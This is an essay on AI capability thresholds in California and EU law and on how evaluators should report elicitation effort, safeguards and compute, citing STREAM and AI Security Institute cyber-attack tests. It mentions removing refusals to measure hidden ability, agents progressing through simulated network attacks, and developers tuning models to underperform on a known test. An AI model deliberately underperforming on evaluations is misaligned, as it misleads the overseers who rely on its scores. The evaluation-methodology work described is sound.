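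A threshold like this is hard to dispute, but it measures what went into the model rather than what the model can do. In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

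Anthropic's strongest models may still be above the threshold. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that "most" is consistent with Mythos and Fable having exceeded it. If so, SB 53 would cover Anthropic as a company but would require a framework only for the models above the threshold. The law encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents involving their other models.

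According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ training FLOPs could miss capable models if used on its own. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June. It expects the change to affect it more than most competitors because it thinks its training is more efficient.

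Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. If the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for

log 10 / log g years

of progress. With g = 3, that is about 2.1 years. A lower threshold also covers more models that pose little risk, since a developer can spend a lot of computing on a model that turns out badly.

Compute is also harder to check than it looks, because laboratories usually keep their figures secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. The California Legislature asked the state's Department of Technology to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. The department must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can adopt them.

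Nor does training compute include test-time compute or other people's improvements, such as a better scaffold.

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but the provider can try to show that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The threshold is therefore not final, but the Act doesn't state the test conditions for resolving a dispute about a model's capabilities.

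### One model under two laws

Suppose the developer of the invented model has annual revenue of $2 billion and offers it in the EU and California. The model used 6 × 10²⁵ operations and scored 5% as shipped, 45% without refusals and 70% after specialist training. The most advanced models on the market have a recorded score of 65% on the same test.

The AI Act's presumption applies because the model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer tries to rebut it by comparing the model's 5% with the leading models' 65%. The rebuttal should fail, because the 5% depends on refusals and the guidelines don't accept safeguards as grounds for rebuttal. A Commission official might reply that the model reached 70%, which is above 65%.

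But suppose the leaders' testers had only removed refusals. The like-for-like score is then 45%, and the model is 20 points behind. If specialist training would raise the leaders to 85%, the model is still 15 points behind when both have had that training. It exceeds the leaders only if we compare its specially trained version with their ordinary ones. On this evidence the developer has a decent case, but it bears the burden of proof and may not know how its competitors tested their models. If it can't find out, its model will probably stay in the class.

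If the developer has signed the Code, it then has to choose misuse actors for its biological scenarios. The weights are public, so the developer can't assume anyone's access will be cut off. A group with $1 million could reach 70%, and so could a poorer group that downloaded the first group's copy.

Under California law, the model isn't a frontier model, whether it scores 5% or 70%, because its training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The developer doesn't have to publish a framework or transparency report for it.

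Suppose the developer then adds reinforcement learning that uses another 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The total is now 1.1 × 10²⁶, so SB 53 applies, even if the extra training improved only the model's chess. The developer has to publish its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If it sets a threshold of 60%, the model scores below the threshold when tested with refusals removed (45%) and above it when tested after specialist training (70%). SB 53 seems to allow either test, as long as the developer accurately describes what it does.

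The EU's rule could cover the right models but leaves room for dispute about each one, while California's rule is clear but has little to do with danger. Test conditions matter under both laws, though in California they come in later and the developer chooses them.

### Open and fixed wording

The best argument for open wording is that test methods change faster than statutes. If lawmakers had required the official ARC-AGI-3 scaffold in early 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's legal score would have stayed low even after better scaffolds showed what the model could do. A duty to use "state-of-the-art" elicitation, as in the Code, becomes more demanding as techniques improve. A developer that doesn't know which test a regulator will use also can't train its model to do badly on that particular test.

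But a company that could be fined should be able to find out in advance what the law requires. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and two careful developers could read its duty to assess capabilities very differently. Leaving test conditions unstated also favours whoever chooses them. A developer can pick a weak test, and a regulator that dislikes a company can demand a stronger test from that company than from its rivals.

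Fixed wording prevents both of these problems but can be exploited in other ways. A developer can stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and leave the rest of the training to customers. If the law names a particular test, the developer can tune the model's refusals to that test.

Lawmakers can put the test conditions that change slowly in the statute and leave the rest to a regulator. A statute can settle whether safeguards count, whether fine-tuning counts and whether two models need equal elicitation, because these are questions of principle. The sentence on safeguards in Order 14110, for example, would work as well today as it did in 2023. The best scaffold or a realistic computing budget may change within months, so those belong in rules that the regulator can update every year.

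New York's Department of Financial Services could require developers under the RAISE Act to assume an attacker with a stated budget and level of skill, and with access to the weights if the developer publishes them. The Code's description of a weight thief shows that officials can write such a definition in a few lines. Any budget they chose would be somewhat arbitrary, and developers might do no more than the rule required. But a developer that thought a $1 million budget was unrealistic could at least dispute the figure before testing began, and everyone would know what "can" meant in its results.

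## Reporting elicitation effort, tools and compute

Even if a rule sets a $1 million budget for elicitation, outsiders can't judge a result unless the developer reports how its testers used the money. Suppose a system card reports that a model scored 40% on a hacking test. If two engineers spent an afternoon on the prompts, a serious attacker could probably do much better. If a skilled team worked for three months and the score didn't rise in the last month, 40% may be close to the best that current methods can do.

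### What a reader needs to know

To reuse a result for another decision, a reader needs roughly these details:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | the version on sale may be a different one, as with Llama 4 Maverick |
| Active safeguards | a refusal can look like an inability |
| Prompts | a score can depend heavily on the format, as OPT-175B's did |
| Tools and scaffold | a poor scaffold can hide an ability, as with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 |
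| Fine-tuning and its data | someone with the weights could do the same |
| Attempts per task, and how the testers chose among them | the best of five answers helps only a user who can recognise it |
| Reasoning setting and token limit | a low limit cuts off long tasks |
| Staff time and skill | an attacker may be able to afford more of both |
| Methods that failed | other testers can skip them, and can see what nobody has tried |

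NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government AI institutes, adds the name of the company that serves the model to the details testers should report. Two hosts can get different results from the same weights if they use different numerical precision or input length limits. The network also wants testers to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones.

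As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using two to five tasks for exploring, 70% to 80% of the total for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score, so that practice tasks stay separate from the final test. A benchmark of 200 tasks might split into 4, 150 and 46. This helps prevent inflated scores but makes the final score less precise. If the model succeeds about half the time, the standard error is 7.4 percentage points with 46 tasks, compared with 3.5 with all 200. The report should therefore give the size of the final set as well as the size of the benchmark.

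If a developer doesn't mention fine-tuning, a reader may wrongly assume that the testers tried it and it didn't help. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, an online collection of evaluation records, treat a missing detail as the absence of a claim, which seems the safest reading.

### The STREAM criteria

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, from August 2025, is a standard for how developers report benchmark results on chemical and biological risks. The researchers behind it consulted 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

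- threat relevance (three criteria): which attacker and capability the test concerns, what scores would count for or against a danger, and a sample question
- test construction and grading (nine): the number and type of questions, and who or what marked the answers
- model elicitation (three): the model version, the safeguards and the methods
- model performance (three): scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions
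- baseline performance (five): how people did on the same test, or another point of comparison
- interpretation (five): the conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, likely improvements, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements

Each criterion has a minimum and a further set of details for full credit. For elicitation they are roughly as follows:

| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit |
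|---|---|---|
| Version | which versions the developer tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether it had all its safeguards | if the developer tested only other versions, how their capabilities differ from the released one's |
| Safeguards | which were active, and whether testers tried to get round them | how rigorous those attempts were, or why there were none |
| Methods | how testers prompted the model and sampled its answers, and any tools, scaffold or fine-tuning | the same in detail, with the prompt design process, fine-tuning data, sampling settings and limits on time or tokens |

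For a simple question-and-answer test, "step-by-step prompting, one answer per question, web search, no scaffold" would nearly meet the minimum for methods. For full credit, the developer would also have to explain how it arrived at the prompt, preferably with an example, and give the token limit and temperature. Meeting only the minimum earns half a point, and full credit earns one point. A report that falls short of the minimum earns nothing, even if it includes some of the details required for full credit. The information has to be in the model report itself, not just in the original benchmark paper.

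Developers can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if they confirm in the report that they gave those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body. For instance, if a developer used a secret method to get round its own filters, the institute could check the method and attest that the testing was rigorous.

The criteria don't cover everything in the first table. They mention staff time only as one way to describe the effort spent bypassing safeguards. Developers must report results under other major test conditions, or say that they have none, but they don't have to list every method that failed.

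STREAM's own examples of good reporting show how hard it is to do. In one invented case, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with a better scaffold, and 63.7% with a larger token budget and the best of five answers. The last step changed two things at once, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the larger budget.

### VERSIO-AI and Audit Cards

STREAM is for people judging a developer's safety claims. Gringras and Salahshoor proposed a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, in 2026 for readers of academic papers, especially papers that test a named model on a practical task such as diagnosis. Its three core items are the exact model version, the level of capability the paper makes claims about (which should match the model it tested), and whether reasoning was on. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that reporting all three takes about 500 characters, or two sentences.

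With those two sentences, a doctor could see that the claim "AI fails at diagnosis" is based on tests of a cheap model with its reasoning turned off. The sentences wouldn't show how hard the researchers had tried, who could have reported all three core items after testing one careless prompt. Other items, including one on sampling, help show this. The 2026 version is a draft for comment, and Gringras and Salahshoor expect to revise the items on sampling and capability level.

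Audit Cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, focus on the circumstances of an evaluation. According to STREAM's summary, they include the evaluators' resources, such as computing and access to data, and any independent review, such as peer review or an audit trail. They would be most useful for deciding how far to trust an evaluator. An official relying on an outside laboratory's test of a new model might want both an Audit Card for the laboratory and the test details listed in STREAM.

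### How existing reports score

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM reporting standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write the standard, which came out after the reports. They chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time.

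Of the 23 criteria counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven, which included the criterion on elicitation methods. Reporting also varied within a single document. The o3 report met or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test, but only 8 of 22 for another.

Small differences in how a test is set up can hide progress. In the o3 report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran its recommended version, which requires the model to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI wasn't concealing anything, since it had disclosed the answer format and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But a reader of the report could easily have concluded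 that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

These reports are too old to show developers' current practice, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving. Academic papers were worse. Gringras and Salahshoor checked 3,052 papers against a list of details such as reasoning mode, tools and prompting, and found that 36 (1.2%) reported every detail that applied. The share was 0.6% for papers from 2023 and 3% for those from 2026.

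*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment, graded what twelve developers promised in their safety policies. For matching elicitation to what attackers could do, OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five developers scored zero. Scores were lower for allowing for later improvements such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds, where no developer scored above 50% and seven scored 10% or less. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that was graded.

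OpenAI scored 90% because its policy describes several elicitation strategies, but its o3 report fell short of STREAM's criterion on elicitation methods. OpenAI may have done excellent elicitation work on o3 without publishing it, but an outsider with only the policy and the report could not tell.

### Measuring the effort

Testers can measure elicitation effort in computing, in fine-tuning or in staff time. For agents, the most useful record is probably a curve of scores against the budget for test-time compute. Often the score rises by about the same amount each time the budget grows tenfold:

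s(B) = a + b × log₁₀ B,

where B is the number of tokens and b is the gain from a tenfold increase.

Suppose an agent attempts a 30-step network attack. It completes four steps with 1 million tokens, nine with 10 million and 14 with 100 million, so b is five steps. At $5 per million tokens, the largest run costs $500. The formula predicts 19 steps for $5,000 and all 30 for about $800,000. An extrapolation that long can't be trusted much, but a tester who stopped at $500 has no good grounds for ruling out that someone with $1 million to spend could complete the attack.

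The curve needn't cost much more than a single score. If testers record how far the agent has got at 1 million and 10 million tokens, one run with 100 million gives all three points. (This can mislead if the agent knows its limit and would have worked differently with a smaller one.)

Testers can report fine-tuning compute as a share of the compute used in the original training. If they train all the weights in the ordinary way, this share is the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by the number of original training tokens, because the number of parameters cancels out. For a model trained on 50 trillion tokens, fine-tuning on 500 million uses 0.001% of the original compute. Harding and Sharadin treat success after a small amount of fine-tuning as evidence that the model already had the ability, and reporting the share would quantify that amount.

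The share is a poor guide to what an attacker can afford, however. For a training run of 10²⁶ operations, 1% is 10²⁴ operations. A chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 690,000 hours to do that many, or about $2 million at $3 an hour. The testers should therefore give the absolute amount too. If they used reinforcement learning, they should include the compute the model used to generate its practice attempts.

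Staff time captures work such as writing scaffolds and reading failed runs. STREAM's example answer has six researchers working for eight weeks, or about 240 expert days. That total covers all the in-house evaluations, so readers can't tell how much time went into each one. Reporting the days spent on each test, along with the score at each stage, would be more informative. If the practice score was 31% after ten days, 40% after 20, 44% after 30 and 45% after 40, the team was probably running out of ideas. If it had jumped from 40% to 52% in the last week, the team stopped too soon.

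An expert day is a rough unit, because a team that has elicited ten models may do more in a day than a new team does in a week. It may also become less meaningful as testers automate the work. NAAIMES mentions using a language model to improve prompts, which could take an hour of someone's time but a lot of compute. Testers who do this should report the compute too.

### When scores are still rising

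The UK's AI Security Institute has found that cyber scores can keep rising throughout the range of token budgets it tests. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps on a corporate network and one with seven on an industrial control system. Performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget, as in the formula above, with no plateau observed.

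If a score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do, so an official can't use it as an upper bound for an attacker with a larger budget. To get an upper bound, testers would have to match the attacker's budget, or extrapolate the curve and add a margin for error. That bound would apply only to the scaffold they used.

A completion rate that stays flat as the token budget grows can also mislead. The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who tried 1 million, 3 million and 10 million tokens would have recorded a completion rate of zero each time, and might have concluded that more compute made no difference. Counting completed steps would have been a better test of whether the model was getting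 closer.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. A model can then do well on short tasks and fail long ones only because it ran out of tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

Sometimes the tasks, rather than the token budget, limit what a test can measure. AISI also estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability on a budget of 2.5 million tokens. The longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded at the longest tasks nearly every time, so the test could not show how long a task would have to be before they started to fail. Longer tasks would have helped to find that length,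 whereas a bigger budget would have made little difference.

### A claim written out in full

Suppose a developer announces that "our model can find security flaws in software". With invented figures, a full version might read:

> Model M (version of 3 November 2026, without refusal training or filters) found the planted security flaw in 65% of 200 small C programs (95% interval 58% to 72%). It ran in version 2 of the developer's scaffold, with a code interpreter and no internet access. It had one attempt per program, at the highest reasoning setting, with a limit of 5 million tokens. An attempt succeeded if the model produced an input that made the program crash. Two engineers each spent 15 days improving the prompts and scaffold on 300 other programs, and the last five days added one percentage point. Adding a second agent to review the first one's work did not help. The team did not fine-tune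 the model on security tasks. The score was still rising at the token limit, from 51% at 50,000 tokens to 58% at 500,000 and 65% at 5 million. The result is a minimum for an attacker who gets past the safeguards and can build a similar scaffold. It is not a maximum for any attacker, and it does not predict what customers will get from the chat product.

The original sentence leaves all of this open. With the full version, a security official can see that more engineering time on this approach would probably add little to the score, but a larger token budget would probably raise it. The official can also see that the test is not enough to support publishing the weights, because the team never tried the fine-tuning that an attacker could do. A software firm can see that it needs a different test, with safeguards on and its own staff writing the prompts. A researcher could compare the 65% with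 another model's score if the other team used the same programs and token limit and put in similar effort.

Developers are most likely to leave out the last two sentences of the claim, but those sentences may save readers the most trouble. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends first that evaluators state their purpose and the uses they want the result to inform.

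A 200-word description of the test conditions is too long for a headline, but a developer could write "65% on small C programs, with one attempt, 5 million tokens and no safeguards" and link to the rest. AISI does something similar in a one-line chart caption that gives the 80% success rule, the set of tasks and the token budget.

### Objections to detailed reporting

Some details would help attackers, and others are trade secrets. A working method for bypassing a filter fits both descriptions. Publishing only part of the method may be enough in many cases. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body, recommends that developers publish a sample question with hazardous details removed, such as the name of the virus, and fully disclose their methods for tests that use public benchmarks. The case for keeping the amount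 of effort secret is much weaker, since an attacker learns little from "30 expert days and 5 million tokens per task".

When developers have to withhold details, an attestation is only as reliable as the attesting body is independent. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, no developer scored above 25% for having outsiders vet or contribute to its evaluation protocols, and all twelve scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. A statement from an institute that could have published a criticism is more credible than one from a contractor that needed the developer's permission to publish.

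Small teams can fairly complain about cost, though more about the cost of testing than of writing the report. STREAM comes with a three-page template, and the researchers found that many criteria take only a few sentences. But a run with ten times the token budget costs about ten times as much. NAAIMES considers it an open question which steps evaluators with few resources should prioritize. A sensible minimum is to describe the work they did, however little. If a report says "one prompt, no tools, one afternoon", readers will know not to treat a low score as evidence of inability.

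Any checklist can also become a box-ticking exercise. STREAM tries to prevent this by asking for specific facts, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key. It grades the reporting, not the test, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a weak evaluation. This is fine as long as nobody mistakes the score for a safety rating. An average score can also hide a serious omission. A report that met 22 of 23 criteria but omitted its elicitation methods would score 96%, though the missing item might be the most important. It therefore helps that STREAM treats a report as sufficient for outside scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion that applies.

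The hardest objection to answer is that a record of effort can't include methods nobody thought of. Two teams can each spend 100 expert days and miss the same method. STREAM asks developers to predict how much the model could improve with better elicitation over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if they publish the weights. The EU Code requires a safety margin, but both the prediction and the margin depend on guesses about future methods. Still, a good description of the test gives other people a chance to find what the testers missed. For instance, a reader who learned that ARC-AGI-3's official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning would have known to try keeping it.
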